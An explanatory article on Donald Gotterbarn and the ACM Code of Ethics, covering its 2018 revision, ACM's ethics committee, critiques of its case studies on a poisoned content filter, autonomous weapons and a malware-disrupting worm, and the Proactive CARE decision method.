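# Donald Gotterbarn and the ACM Code of Ethics in practice: case studies, advice and enforcement

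## Gotterbarn, the ethics committee and the 2018 Code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a scholarly and professional society for people who work in computing. It had 103,009 members in its 2025 financial year, more than half of them outside the United States, according to *New role* (Crick, 2026), a post on Crick's election as ACM's secretary/treasurer. Every member agrees to abide by the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct ("the Code"), which consists of 25 numbered principles, each with explanatory guidance. Donald Gotterbarn, who trained as a philosopher and later taught software engineering, chaired the task force that wrote the current version. ACM Council, the society's governing body, adopted it on June 22, 2018.

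ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE) is responsible for the Code. It is separate from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which has the same initials. ACM's committee publishes case studies that apply the Code, advises people who face a decision, and handles complaints against members.

### Gotterbarn's route to the Code

Gotterbarn holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Rochester and a master of divinity degree. According to East Tennessee State University's *Gotterbarn receives ACM award* (2018), he joined the university in 1990 to help set up a master's program in software engineering, and founded its Software Engineering Ethics Research Institute in 1996. His own software work, as listed in ACM's speaker biography *Donald Gotterbarn*, includes consulting on medical and financial systems, software for the U.S. and Saudi navies, and the certification of software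 for vote-counting machines and missile defense.

ACM adopted its first code of conduct in 1972, and Gotterbarn helped develop the version that replaced it in 1992. He later chaired the committee that wrote a separate code for software engineers, a joint project of ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. The committee delivered a first draft in December 1996, and the two societies approved the final text in November and December 1998.

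The main disagreement during that work was over what kind of document a code of ethics should be. According to Gotterbarn (1999), in *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, some reviewers trusted the character of professionals and wanted a short, inspiring text. Others wanted exact duties, and one asked for the number of tests that would count as adequate testing. Wording that satisfied one group displeased the other, so the committee compromised by issuing short and long versions and including advice on making ethical decisions in the preamble.

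Gotterbarn also found two faults in existing codes. They presented a finite list of principles as if it were complete, so readers might ignore anything not on it, and they gave little help when two rules of equal rank conflicted. The software engineering code addressed the second fault by ranking the well-being of the public above loyalty to an employer or to the profession. Both concerns shaped the 2018 Code too.

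### What COPE does and who runs it

Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* sets out the committee's charge for the year to June 2024. COPE publicizes and interprets the Code, which includes answering questions from members, industry and ACM's governing bodies. It runs activities to teach ethical decision making, reviews the Code and its enforcement policy, and recommends updates to both. It also helps handle complaints under the Code and ACM's harassment policy, and assists ACM's awards committee. ACM's Publications Board handles complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, according to an article on sanctions in *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine.

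The committee had 21 members on June 30, 2024. As far as Wolf knew, four came from industry. Three were from Europe and the rest were based in the United States. Ten were late in their careers and one was at an early stage. That is a narrow membership for a body that interprets a code meant for practitioners worldwide, and Wolf reported efforts to widen it.

Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf were co-chairs when the Code came out in 2018. By 2024 Wolf was sole chair, Catherine Flick was vice chair, and Gotterbarn was past chair. According to Wolf's report, Gotterbarn was in charge of work with UNESCO on using the Code in an accountability framework for AI, of talks with BCS, the British computing society, about adopting the Code, and of follow-up with the international federation IFIP, which had already adopted it. He and Wolf shared responsibility for a planned series of twelve articles explaining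 the Code and a study of its role in AI ethics.

Wolf's term as chair ran to June 30, 2026. It is unclear who has led COPE since then, as web searches turn up neither a successor nor an extension of Wolf's term. In 2024, the committee told ACM Council that it was reorganizing its leadership with succession in mind.

### How the Code came to be rewritten

ACM Council asked COPE for an update because computing had moved into areas the 1992 authors had not had to consider. *Making a Positive Impact*, the Communications of the ACM article that presented the first draft, cites pacemakers, insulin pumps, and computer decisions about whom to audit or who receives a heart transplant. The task force published three drafts for comment over about two years.

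East Tennessee State University calls Gotterbarn the "chief architect" of the Code. He led the effort, but many people did the writing, so it is rarely possible to tell which sentences are his. ACM's (2018) booklet of the Code lists about two dozen others on the task force. One of them, the computer scientist Michael Kirkpatrick, writes in *ACM Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)* that he rewrote the guidance under the principles to incorporate comments from thousands of members.

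### The four sections and the principles that matter most here

Section 1 of the Code has seven general ethical principles, and section 2 has nine professional responsibilities. Section 3 has seven principles for leaders, meaning anyone with influence over a group, whatever their title. Section 4 has two principles on compliance.

Principle 1.1, "Contribute to society and to human well-being", obliges professionals to use their skills to benefit everyone their work affects. When groups' interests conflict, the less advantaged should get more attention and priority. Under Principle 3.1, the public good should be the central concern in all professional computing work. According to its guidance, professionals should explicitly weigh the public good at each stage of a system's life, from research and requirements through testing to disposal.

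Principle 1.2 is "Avoid harm", where harm means negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. People who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as possible, while those who build harm into a system on purpose must ensure it is ethically justified. In both cases they should keep the harm to a minimum. The task force sharpened the definitions of intended and unintended harm after respondents pointed out that most systems do some harm. It also modified the guidance after others objected that the principle was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are meant in part to cause harm. A Communications of the ACM article on the second draft cites self-defense and just war as cases where causing harm may not be unethical. Principle 1.2 therefore permits work on a weapon but requires its builders to justify it. The principle also requires people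 to report signs of risk and allows whistleblowing when leaders do nothing, with a warning that careless reports can themselves do harm.

Under 1.3, "Be honest and trustworthy", professionals should disclose a system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties. Respondents had asked the task force to explicitly mention algorithmic transparency and systems that learn. The task force preferred general wording that would also fit later inventions. It extended the guidance on honesty to cover technologies "opaque even to their developers", as Gotterbarn and co-authors wrote in *ACM Code of Ethics*, the Communications of the ACM article that presented the third draft.

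The adopted text of Principle 2.5, which covers thorough evaluation of computer systems, their impacts and their risks, is more specific. Its guidance is that professionals should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Gotterbarn explained the reasoning to his university in 2018. When machines write their own programs, he said, "Predictability becomes more difficult, so your responsibility is greater." The guidance doesn't specify how often to reassess risks or what counts as "reliably", so a team has to decide both and defend its decisions.

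Under Principle 2.7, professionals should also be open with people who are not directly involved. They should help the public understand computing, including the limitations and vulnerabilities of systems, and respectfully correct misleading information.

Principle 1.4, "Be fair and take action not to discriminate", bars prejudicial discrimination on a long list of grounds and treats harassment as a form of it. Under its guidance, even a careful decision process needs some way for people to seek redress, and failing to design for inclusiveness may be unfair discrimination. Both points are relevant to software that makes decisions about people.

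Principle 2.3 requires professionals to obey laws and their organization's policies unless they have a compelling ethical justification for doing otherwise. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it. Under 2.8, they should not access other people's systems or data without a reasonable belief that they are authorized or a compelling belief that access serves the public good. Public accessibility alone does not imply authorization. In exceptional circumstances, a professional may break into a malicious system to disrupt it, but must take extraordinary precautions to avoid harming others.

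Principle 3.7, new in the 2018 revision, covers systems that "become integrated into the infrastructure of society", which can happen without their designers planning it. Leaders who develop such systems should set policies for fair access and monitor how society uses them, since the organization's duties are likely to change as more people adopt the system. Where no suitable standard of care exists, professionals have a duty to see that someone develops one.

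Finally, under 4.2, violations of the Code are "inconsistent with membership in the ACM". A member who recognizes a breach should consider reporting it to ACM, which may lead to remedial action. The word "consider" leaves the decision to report with the member.

### Why the Code is not an algorithm

According to the preamble, the Code is a basis for making ethical decisions, "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Gotterbarn repeated the point at the launch, in a statement published in Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. He had already written in 1999 that applying such a code takes moral judgment, so nobody should treat it as a complete procedure for telling right from wrong.

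One reason is that principles can conflict. Gotterbarn and co-authors counted 76 uses of "should" in the third draft and only three of "must", and defended the imbalance. If a professional must follow two principles but can follow only one, they violate the Code even when their choice is ethically right. With "should", they can put one principle ahead of the other and explain why. The public good carries extra weight in such conflicts, which helps most when the public's interests conflict with an employer's. It helps less when two parts of the public want different things. In those cases, the main guide is the priority that principle 1.1 gives to the less advantaged.

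A second reason is that a checklist can miss the people a system affects. In their introduction to the booklet, Gotterbarn and Wolf describe a reading app that can enlarge its type for people with poor sight, but gives the instructions for doing so in a tiny font. The app meets its technical requirement but, in their judgment, fails ethically. They also warn that considering one principle alone often gives an incomplete answer, so a professional has to read the principles together and decide how they bear on each possible action.

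General wording also means that each new technology doesn't need its own code. In *Leveraging the ACM Code Of Ethics against ethical snake oil*, a talk for ACM members, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2020) mocked the spread of separate codes for AI and the habit of each group writing its own.

Some respondents objected that "the public good" was so vague as to be meaningless, and pointed out that societies differ. The task force conceded that the term was broad but kept it, arguing that a code for a global audience could not list every society and that people do share some notion of good. *Keep the ACM Code of Ethics As It Is*, a letter to the editor in Communications of the ACM, urged members to reject the changes altogether, partly because its writer thought they would oblige members to enforce hiring quotas. Aspirational wording also makes the code harder to enforce, because ACM uses the same text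 to judge complaints, and it is harder to hold a person to a "should" that may give way to another "should" than to a fixed rule.

Some evidence also suggests that reading the Code changes little. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, reviews a study in which researchers gave software engineers and students 11 ethical decisions from real incidents and concluded that ACM's code had no observable effect. Such a survey cannot measure what months of teaching or discussion might do. But if professionals must supply the judgment themselves, a list of principles gives them little practice, and worked examples and advice are an obvious way to provide some.

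### The Integrity Project

The task force had seen this need from the start. Along with the first draft, it announced the Integrity Project, an effort to promote ethical behavior in computing, and warned that a code in "the unread appendix of a book" has little influence. At that point it planned webinars, videos and podcasts for schools and industry. It later left some suggestions from the consultation on the drafts out of the third draft, mostly because it thought the Code already covered them. But it considered some of these suggestions excellent, and in response it began designing examples, cases and more detailed explanations to supplement the Code.

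ACM (2018) announced the new Code on July 17, 2018. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* reported that the Integrity Project opened to the public at the same time. The project consisted of case studies about particular dilemmas and an advice column, "Ask an Ethicist", to which technology workers and leaders could send questions. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that the Code was not a comprehensive list of choices and that new circumstances would bring unprecedented challenges. Kirkpatrick, COPE's education coordinator, says he wrote the case studies.

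### The Code since 2018

The 2018 Code still appears to be in force. COPE's projects for 2023–24 did not include revising it, although the committee finished updating the enforcement policy in March 2024.

ACM's leadership has meanwhile looked for ways to use the Code more widely. In February 2023 Yannis Ioannidis, then ACM's president, announced ten Presidential Task Forces in a column in Communications of the ACM. One was to spread knowledge of the Code, without rewriting it, and to investigate how a code for individuals might become relevant to companies. He promised reports from all ten by early fall. When he stood for a second term, he wrote in *ACM Statement* that the task forces were "at various stages of development" and that the one on the Code aimed to "actionalize" its principles.

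In its report for the year to June 2024, COPE said it was ready "to lead and assist" the task force, which suggests that it was not yet running it. Ioannidis left office in the summer of 2026, and the task force does not appear to have published a report or recommendation. Since June 2023, under Wolf and Flick, COPE has been exploring the related question of how the Code might apply to people who are not ACM members.

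## How the case studies apply the Code to automated systems

Each of ACM's published case studies consists of a story, usually a few paragraphs long, and an analysis. The story describes a decision that somebody has made or is about to make. The analysis matches each act by the people in the story to principles of the Code, usually with a finding that the act upheld or violated a principle. A note under each case explains that the names and events are fictitious and the purpose is educational.

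ACM's website lists seven cases, most without a byline. Kirkpatrick, who says he wrote them, signed the introduction to the five cases that ACM printed in its 2018 booklet of the Code. None of the current cases lists Gotterbarn as an author, although by 2018 he had been writing cases of this kind for 25 years.

### Earlier cases by Gotterbarn and his co-authors

In 1993 Gotterbarn and three co-authors applied the previous year's Code to nine invented cases in Communications of the ACM. Kremer's *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, a University of Calgary course page, summarizes them. In one, an employment agency orders software that will list qualified white applicants ahead of nonwhite ones, and men ahead of women. The article advises the designer to ask the client why, and to refuse to build the system if the aim is to favor white men. The client requests the bias in this case, but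 in later cases about machine learning, bias can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

The article is less definite about a consultant whose client wants cheap, weak security for a database of salaries and medical records. She should try to educate the client. If that fails, she may have to choose between her contract and the employees' privacy, and the article doesn't specify which.

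Gotterbarn and Miller (2004), in *Computer Ethics in the Undergraduate Curriculum*, discussed almost the same story under the software engineering code and did say what the consultant should do. She should admit that she was wrong to offer the weak option, withdraw it, and probably leave the project if the client still insists. They considered the objection that the client would hire someone with fewer scruples, and replied that she is responsible for her own actions whatever the next person does. Their answer is probably firmer partly because that code ranks the public first.

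The test case for safety was an experimental fighter jet. Its control software has passed every simulation since a repair, but the quality manager suspects a deeper design flaw. Gotterbarn and Miller put the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the software, concluding that the manager should not approve it without a well-founded belief that it is safe. They suggested a short delay for more testing.

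Gotterbarn and Miller (2009) turned to real accidents in a later article, *The Public Is the Priority*. In one, a Qantas jet suddenly dived on October 7, 2008, injuring 51 people. A faulty unit had sent wildly inaccurate readings to the flight control computers, which pushed the nose down in response. Another involved radiotherapy planning software in Panama that accepted data by several methods, checked the data for only some of them, and produced a treatment plan either way. Twenty-eight patients received too much radiation, and the error contributed to 17 deaths. The manufacturer had disclaimed all responsibility for the accuracy of the results. Gotterbarn and Miller rejected the view that such failures are merely technical or mainly the users' fault. In both accidents, the software acted on input that its designers should have designed it to check.

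### Blocker Plus

Bad input is also the problem in ACM's *Case Study* on malicious inputs to content filters. Blocker Plus is a fictional web filter for public schools and libraries, which must block material harmful to minors under the U.S. Children's Internet Protection Act. Parents also use it at home. At first it relied on a central blacklist, but the list was hard to keep current, so the company began training a model on feedback from home and library users. The company was pleased with the early results, so it put the model into the live product and kept training it on user feedback.

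Then complaints came in that the filter was blocking pages about gay and lesbian marriage, vaccination, climate change and other subjects the law doesn't cover. Early investigation suggested that activist groups had used the feedback channel to corrupt the model, an attack called data poisoning. The company's leaders saw no easy way to correct the model, so they closed the accounts linked to the activists but kept using it, hoping to fix it eventually. They judged that going back to an outdated model, which let through known bad content, carried more legal and business risk.

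ACM's analysis finds that the company met two principles and broke eight, and that the activists broke one.

| Principle | Finding | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Contribute to well-being; 2.3 Respect rules | Company generally met them | It follows a federal law that protects children, and adults can have the filter turned off |
| 2.5 Evaluate systems and risks | Company broke it | It deployed machine learning without extraordinary care |
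| 2.9 Design secure systems | Company broke it | The design had no protection against deliberate misuse |
| 1.2 Avoid harm | Company broke it | The filter suppressed information of legitimate public interest and safety |
| 1.4 Be fair | Company broke it | The filter discriminated by sexual orientation |
| 1.3 Be honest; 2.4 Professional review; 2.7 Public understanding | Company broke them | It made no attempt to disclose the system's limitations adequately |
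| 3.7 Care for infrastructure | Company broke it | Schools depend on the filter, and its maker neither protected it nor disclosed its limits |
| 2.8 Authorized access | Activists broke it | They had no reason to think that malicious input was authorized |

The findings on 2.5 and 2.9 are the easiest to defend. A company that lets strangers train its filter should expect some of them to try to mislead it. The finding on 2.4 is harder to follow, because that principle is about seeking and giving professional review. The reasoning is presumably that users and librarians can't review a system whose limits they don't know, but the analysis doesn't include this explanation.

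The finding against the activists also needs more argument. They used a channel that the company had opened for user feedback, so the breach must lie in how they used it. The story presents the activists as acting in bad faith, but some parents sincerely believe that pages about vaccination harm children, and a filter company would have to decide when honest feedback becomes an attack. Some activists might also invoke the public-good exception in 2.8, and the analysis doesn't address whether they could.

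ACM's booklet has a shorter and milder version of the case. It describes the harm and discrimination as "raising concerns" under 1.2 and 1.4, while the website calls them violations. The booklet doesn't mention honesty, professional review or public understanding, and it makes no finding against the activists.

### Whether to keep the corrupted model

Blocker Plus's leaders had to decide whether to go back to the old model. ACM says their response made the moral problem worse, but the specific fault it identifies is their failure to disclose. It does not say whether they should have restored the old model. By this reasoning, a company that published a frank notice about its filter would have addressed three of the eight breaches while still blocking pages about vaccination.

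The Code's duty to undo unintended harm (1.2) and its caution about unpredictable systems (2.5) both favor rolling back to the old model. But that model would expose children to material that schools must block by law. The company's stated reason, legal and business risk, leaves out the people who can't reach the blocked pages.

Staff may also have had options in between. They could have restored the old model and added the known bad pages to a blacklist by hand, or kept the new one and manually unblocked the affected subjects. In either case, they could have stopped the model from learning from user feedback until they had a defense, since closing accounts doesn't prevent the same people from opening new ones. It isn't clear from the story whether any of this was practical. The story also omits how many pages were wrongly blocked and how much harmful content the old model missed, and a sensible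 decision would depend on both.

ACM's booklet avoids the problem by leaving out the decision to keep the model. It ends by saying that the company "must correct these issues" but doesn't explain how.

### Q Industries

ACM's case study on automated active response weaponry is about Q Industries, a defense contractor that gradually arms its autonomous vehicles. Q began with bomb-defusing robots and crowd-monitoring drones, which its customers used in conflict zones and at non-violent protests. People attacked the machines with rocks and guns. Q responded by adding facial recognition to record who was present and identify possible threats, and later added automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons.

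In secret meetings, several governments then asked Q for lethal responses, from shooting known individuals to releasing small explosives. When Q's leadership agreed, several of the original engineers resigned. Some of them had already warned that the non-lethal weapons had too little protection against tampering, so someone could replace the tear gas with a poison. Knowing that the engineers planned to speak out, Q sued them for violating their confidentiality agreements.

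ACM finds that Q went wrong well before the lethal weapons. Facial recognition at protests could suppress free speech and association, which are human rights under Principle 1.1, and Q did not take the care with machine learning that 2.5 calls for. Governments could use the tools to discriminate (1.4), and the cameras invaded bystanders' privacy (1.6). The non-lethal weapons could subject innocent people to pain or death without due process, so Q had not minimized the harm and could not justify it under 1.2. Q's leaders also failed to meet 3.1 because they put other aims ahead of the public good.

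Starting this early is a strength of the analysis because it gives a team at a company like Q grounds to object while the proposal is still a camera feature. But ACM doesn't separately assess the lethal weapons, which were the reason the engineers resigned. Since 1.2 doesn't rule out weapons, the analysis could also have considered whether any armed autonomous vehicle could be justified, for example one that an army uses only against enemy combatants.

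More contentiously, ACM concludes that Principles 1.2, 1.7 and 2.7 would justify the engineers in breaking their agreements in order to warn the public. Principle 1.7 makes an exception to confidentiality for evidence that someone has violated the law or the Code. However, under its guidance professionals should disclose such evidence only to "appropriate authorities", and Q's engineers meant to go public. The case for going public therefore rests on the whistleblowing guidance in 1.2 and the duty to inform the public in 2.7, although ACM also cites 1.7 in support.

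ACM then calls Q's lawsuit justified as well, because under 2.3 people who break a rule must accept responsibility for doing so. The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, since civil disobedience has a long tradition of breaking a rule for good reason and accepting the penalty. But the engineers' duty to accept the consequences doesn't show that Q was right to impose them, particularly when ACM has just found that Q's leaders disregarded the public good. Suing people who are about to warn of a danger may also silence them. The analysis gives no guidance to an executive at Q who is deciding whether to drop the case.

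One case by Gotterbarn and Miller concerns a company's secret project to deceive radar that sees through walls. The deception would shift a target's apparent position by several meters without the user's knowledge, and the company could sell the radar to one side and the deception to its adversaries. Weapons aimed with the false readings might hit the wrong people. Gotterbarn and Miller advised the programmer to consult managers, an ethics adviser or lawyer, and then executives, and to go outside the company only if it still insisted on endangering the public. They warned that whistleblowing could have catastrophic personal consequences.

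In their 2020 talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf described options between resigning quietly and leading a public outcry, such as showing the company what it could gain by refusing the work. Q's engineers had raised at least one concern before they left. The case leaves out how far up the company they took it, and whether they needed to go public depends a good deal on that.

### Malware Disruption

ACM's *Case Study* on malware disruption largely defends an automated attack. Rogue Services is a web host that promises to keep its customers online "no matter what". Some are ordinary online retailers, but most deal in spam and malicious software. Rogue refuses requests to remove the spam and malware customers, and its country's laws don't adequately prohibit what it does. Security companies and government organizations then release a worm, a program that spreads by itself, into Rogue's network. The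 worm takes the machines offline and destroys much of their data, including that of legitimate customers. Spam drops sharply, new infections by several kinds of ransomware stop, and no other internet provider reports damage.

According to ACM, Rogue violated Principles 1.1, 1.2, 2.8 and 3.1. The worm's creators intended harm, so Principle 1.2 required them to justify it. ACM accepts their justification because the services they attacked were clearly harmful and the worm had mechanisms to confine it to Rogue's systems. ACM also accepts that, under Principle 2.8, they had a compelling belief that their unauthorized access served the public good.

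ACM grants that the retailers could "rightfully object" to losing their data and that a better solution would have included more precautions. It doesn't say how much loss to innocent parties would have made the attack wrong, or how to compare a shop's lost records with the ransomware infections that the attack prevented. It is debatable whether releasing a worm that wiped out much of the data on the network met the standard of extraordinary precautions in Principle 2.8.

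The fuller version in ACM's booklet is set before the attack, while the team is still deciding. It includes the risks that the worm might escape or fail, and that vigilantes might cite it as a precedent. It advises resorting to malicious actions only when other approaches have failed. It also describes a real incident from November 2008, when the web host McColo's internet provider cut it off. This disrupted several of the world's largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers) without a destructive worm. The booklet doesn't discuss whether the team could have had Rogue disconnected in the same way.

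### Analysis or rulings

The natural reply to these complaints is that COPE meant the cases to teach analysis, not to serve as rulings. *A draft of a potential ACM case study*, an April 2018 blog post by a computing teacher at Grinnell College, is good evidence for this. According to the post, the committee wanted cases that generally drew on real situations and ideally had no clear solution, so that readers could practice thinking through complex problems. The teacher's own draft, about a university whose online lectures lack proper captions for deaf viewers, ends with questions about what the university could do and how each option would affect people.

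The long lists of principles also make more sense as a teaching tool. ACM's booklet warns that students tend to focus on one obviously relevant principle, and suggests a "scavenger hunt" through the Code. In its example, a programmer thinks sloppy targeting is acceptable in a bomb with a large blast area because Principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. Students search the other principles for people and duties the programmer has missed. Gotterbarn and Miller had staged classroom debates in which students defended one of two decisions. The question of whether Blocker Plus should roll back its model would suit such a debate well, and printing an answer might spoil the exercise.

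This reply is less convincing because the cases don't consistently avoid rulings. ACM rules that Blocker Plus broke eight principles and that Q's lawsuit is justified. In a booklet case about linking anonymized medical and social media records, it advises a researcher against publicly releasing the linking code. In another, it tells a manager that she must deal with an abusive team leader. The analyses tend to give a definite ruling when someone has plainly behaved badly but not when every option hurts somebody, which is when a professional would most want help.

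A case study can teach that kind of choice without dictating the answer by setting out the options and the considerations for and against each. The booklet does some of this in the two cases it works through in full, on malware and on linked data, using a four-step method called CARE that COPE later developed into separate guidance. The booklet only summarizes the Blocker Plus case, and the website's analysis of it goes straight to the findings.

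### The other cases, and the absence of generative AI

The remaining cases on ACM's website cover a heart implant with a possible security flaw, the abusive team leader, a shopping site designed to trick customers into expensive purchases, and a collaboration tool that some disabled people can't use. In the shopping site case, ACM's *Case Study* on dark UX patterns, a developer objects to the deceptive design, and his manager replies that the client asked for it. ACM faults the company for its weak testing and policies but, as in the Blocker Plus case, doesn't say what the developer should have done next.

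Horton's *Case* (2022), on the collaboration tool, is the newest case study with a known date and the only one credited to an outside author. It is also the most practical, because Horton explains what the company should have done at each stage, including repairing the serious accessibility defects before building anything else. Horton argues that this would have cost less than supporting two versions of the product.

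Searches found no ACM case study added in 2025 or 2026. None of the seven on the website concerns generative AI or AI agents, so the closest match for a team working on either is probably still Blocker Plus, whose model learns from its users.

Engineering societies have also considered cases involving AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) published a case about an author who says he used ChatGPT only to polish a paper but can't produce an earlier draft. ASCE asks whether its conduct committee would be likely to find a violation of its code. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has considered an engineer's use of AI, drawing on an older case about whether engineers may sign and seal documents prepared with computer-aided drafting systems.

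## Advice for computing professionals before they decide

Professionals who have a decision to make can consult COPE's advice column, Ask an Ethicist. COPE also has a list of questions, called Proactive CARE, that a person or team can work through without the committee's help.

### Ask an Ethicist

COPE handled questions about the Code before it had a column, and in 2016 Communications of the ACM reported that they arrived often. Since the Integrity Project opened in 2018, anyone has been able to submit a question about computing ethics through an online form, and COPE publishes answers to some of them on its website. In *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives*, published in The Conversation, Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, described the column as a blog and video series open to the public. The name may be older than the column, since Catherine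 Flick, later COPE's vice chair, published *Ask an ethicist*, an article about a technique for engaging with industry, in 2016.

A public column works best for questions that many people share. It is less useful to someone who has to decide within days or whose employer would recognize the story.

It is unclear whether COPE still answers questions this way. SIGGRAPH Asia's *Real-Time Live! Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct Reference Links* (2026), a list from a computer graphics conference, still included the column in April 2026. But the column is not among the 16 projects in Wolf's report for the year to June 2024, and web searches found neither a recent answer nor the text of an older one.

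### Proactive CARE

ACM's *Proactive CARE for Computing Professionals* (2021) has 29 questions in four steps: Consider, Analyze, Review and Evaluate. It builds on the booklet's CARE method, and Gotterbarn and Wolf presented an intermediate version in their 2020 talk. It is a COPE document, with special thanks to five people, including Gotterbarn, Wolf and Kirkpatrick.

This invented example shows how a team might use it. A company wants software to reject weak job applications before a recruiter reads them. It tests the filter on 10,000 applications that recruiters have also read. A rejection is wrongful if the recruiters would have interviewed the applicant.

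| Applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the country | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| Trained abroad | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| All | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |

The filter wrongly rejects people who trained abroad four times as often as other applicants, and they make up 31% of the wrongful rejections. A manager who sees only the overall wrongful rejection rate of 2.6% would probably be satisfied. That rate is close to the larger group's 2% because nine in ten applicants belong to that group.

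Even the 8% understates how often the filter rejects good candidates, because it is a share of all applicants, including those the company would have turned down anyway. If one applicant in five in each group deserved an interview, the filter would be rejecting 10% of the good candidates trained in the country and 40% of those trained abroad.

The team begins with the **Consider** step, asking who the system might affect, who can act, whose expertise the project needs and what the alternatives are. Here the people affected include applicants, recruiters and hiring managers, and the developers probably need advice from an employment lawyer and someone who understands foreign qualifications. They could launch the filter as it is, repair it first, or have recruiters check every rejection.

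Another question in this step is about historical injustices that are "not readily apparent". If the company trained its filter on past hiring decisions, and its recruiters used to pass over foreign degrees, the filter may have learned to do the same. If the recruiters who judged the 10,000 applications in the test are still biased, they would have missed some good candidates too, and the true gap would be larger than the table shows.

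In the **Analyze** step, the team takes each alternative and works out which rights and obligations are at stake, which values conflict, and which principles and technical facts matter most. Principle 1.4 covers both the unequal error rates and the applicants' need for a means of redress, while Principle 2.5 applies to any machine learning in the filter. Fairness also conflicts with privacy here, because the company can't compare error rates between groups without recording which group each applicant belongs to.

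None of the 29 questions is specifically about error rates by group, so the team has to think of checking them itself. A random sample of 500 applications would include about 50 from people trained abroad, and about four of those would be wrongful rejections. That is too few for a reliable estimate, so the team should sample more applications from people trained abroad.

**Review.** The team then looks at its authority and policies, picks the most compelling alternative, and plans for bad consequences and other people's reactions. Suppose the filter rejects 7,000 applicants and a recruiter needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of one recruiter's time, and managers may well object. If the team thinks of a new option, it goes back to the first two steps. For example, the filter could rank applications without rejecting any. Recruiters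 could also check only the rejected applicants who trained abroad, but the team would need to ask the lawyer about treating the groups differently.

**Evaluate.** Finally, the team decides which option is fairest, identifies its trade-offs and side effects, and plans how to tell the people affected and monitor the results. The company could tell applicants that software screens them and offer a human review on request. It could also measure both error rates in every hiring round and set in advance the gap at which it would switch the filter off.

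The method's main weakness is that it has no threshold for an acceptable result. Two teams could answer every question honestly, and one might launch the filter while the other abandoned it. This is consistent with COPE's view that the Code is not an algorithm, but it also lets a team use the questions to justify a decision it has already made. Writing the answers down would make this easier to spot, although the document doesn't call for it.

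There is also no explicit question about whether to build the system at all. Gotterbarn and Wolf raised that question in 2020 about contact-tracing apps for COVID-19. A team can include not building among its alternatives, but a team with a deadline may overlook that option.

### Planned documents and workshops

In April 2022, COPE began work on further help of this kind, a series of twelve articles it calls the Code Support Documents. By June 2024, it had spent $7,815 of a $10,000 budget. It intended to publish the articles on a blog over the following year and find a publication to promote them, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

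COPE was also considering workshops built on Proactive CARE for professionals who lack confidence in computing ethics. These would use a general framework that COPE could adapt to different subfields. It proposed a separate workshop on using the Code in a university computing lab's research and publication practices. According to Wolf, COPE was also working on tools to make ethics part of a company's daily work.

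### Gotterbarn and Wolf on AI codes and secret tests

In their 2020 talk, Gotterbarn and Wolf objected to separate AI codes and to secret tests. Some companies test their own products, announce that the products passed, and refuse to show anyone the tests because they are proprietary. Gotterbarn and Wolf compared such assurances to snake-oil sellers' claims and cited South Carolina voting machines that had recorded more votes than there were voters.

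In their slides, they mock separate AI codes more than they argue against them, but the rest of the talk suggests a reason to oppose such codes. Most of the causes of harm they described have little to do with any particular technology. Developers concentrate on getting a system to work and lose sight of the people it affects. Many also accept what Gotterbarn and Wolf called the "Fatal Premise" that only bad people do bad things, so a good person needn't worry about ethics. A new code for AI wouldn't remove either cause.

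The strongest counterargument is that people may ignore a general code if it doesn't mention their work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adapted ACM's code for AI professionals. This supports Gotterbarn and Wolf's view that the existing principles carry over to AI, but it also suggests that AAAI saw some value in a version for its own field.

Much of their practical advice was for managers. They recommended writing the relevant principles into a project's planning documents and requirements, and giving regular reminders instead of an annual 15-minute training session. Line managers should ask employees in performance reviews whether anything about the system worries them, and keep those reviews separate from decisions about pay. For job interviews, Gotterbarn and Wolf suggested asking candidates what would concern them about writing a ventilator timer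 that switches the machine off for three hours after 22 hours of continuous use. A candidate should mention the risk to the patient, not just the code.

They also wanted teams to make ethical decisions together, which reduces the need for a "Moral Hero" who blows the whistle alone. For the same reason, they favored internal channels where staff can raise concerns without retribution.

### The AI responsibility gap

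The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where no human can be morally responsible for what a machine does. In *Closing the AI Responsibility Gap with the Code of Ethics*, Gotterbarn and Wolf (2024) argued that the debate about this gap relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility.

The advice begins with the philosopher John Ladd's distinction between negative and positive responsibility. Negative responsibility is blame that people assign after something has gone wrong, and they put much of their effort into finding excuses. Positive responsibility is a duty to do what ought to be done, including preventing harm that may never happen. A person can have this duty even when their connection to the harm is indirect.

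According to Gotterbarn and Wolf, people who worry about the gap mostly look for negative responsibility. They search for the event that caused the harm, and a developer can reply that the system was too complex for anyone to have caused it. But developers still have a duty to take care beforehand, even when a system is complex. Principle 2.2 of the Code includes awareness of a system's social context in professional competence, so developers are responsible for trying to avoid the harms they can anticipate. Gotterbarn and Wolf concluded that the Code and Proactive CARE can help developers reduce or even eliminate the gap.

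They drew a parallel with the "software crisis" of the 1960s, when many software projects failed. People blamed developers, who learned how to find errors in a finished program but not how to prevent similar errors in the next one. Developers often blamed clients for poor specifications.

Munch and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can be good when a machine decides as well as a human would, because it spares someone the harm of being blamed. Gotterbarn and Wolf replied that this argument, too, treats responsibility as blame. They added that companies can use the supposed gap to justify building harmful systems.

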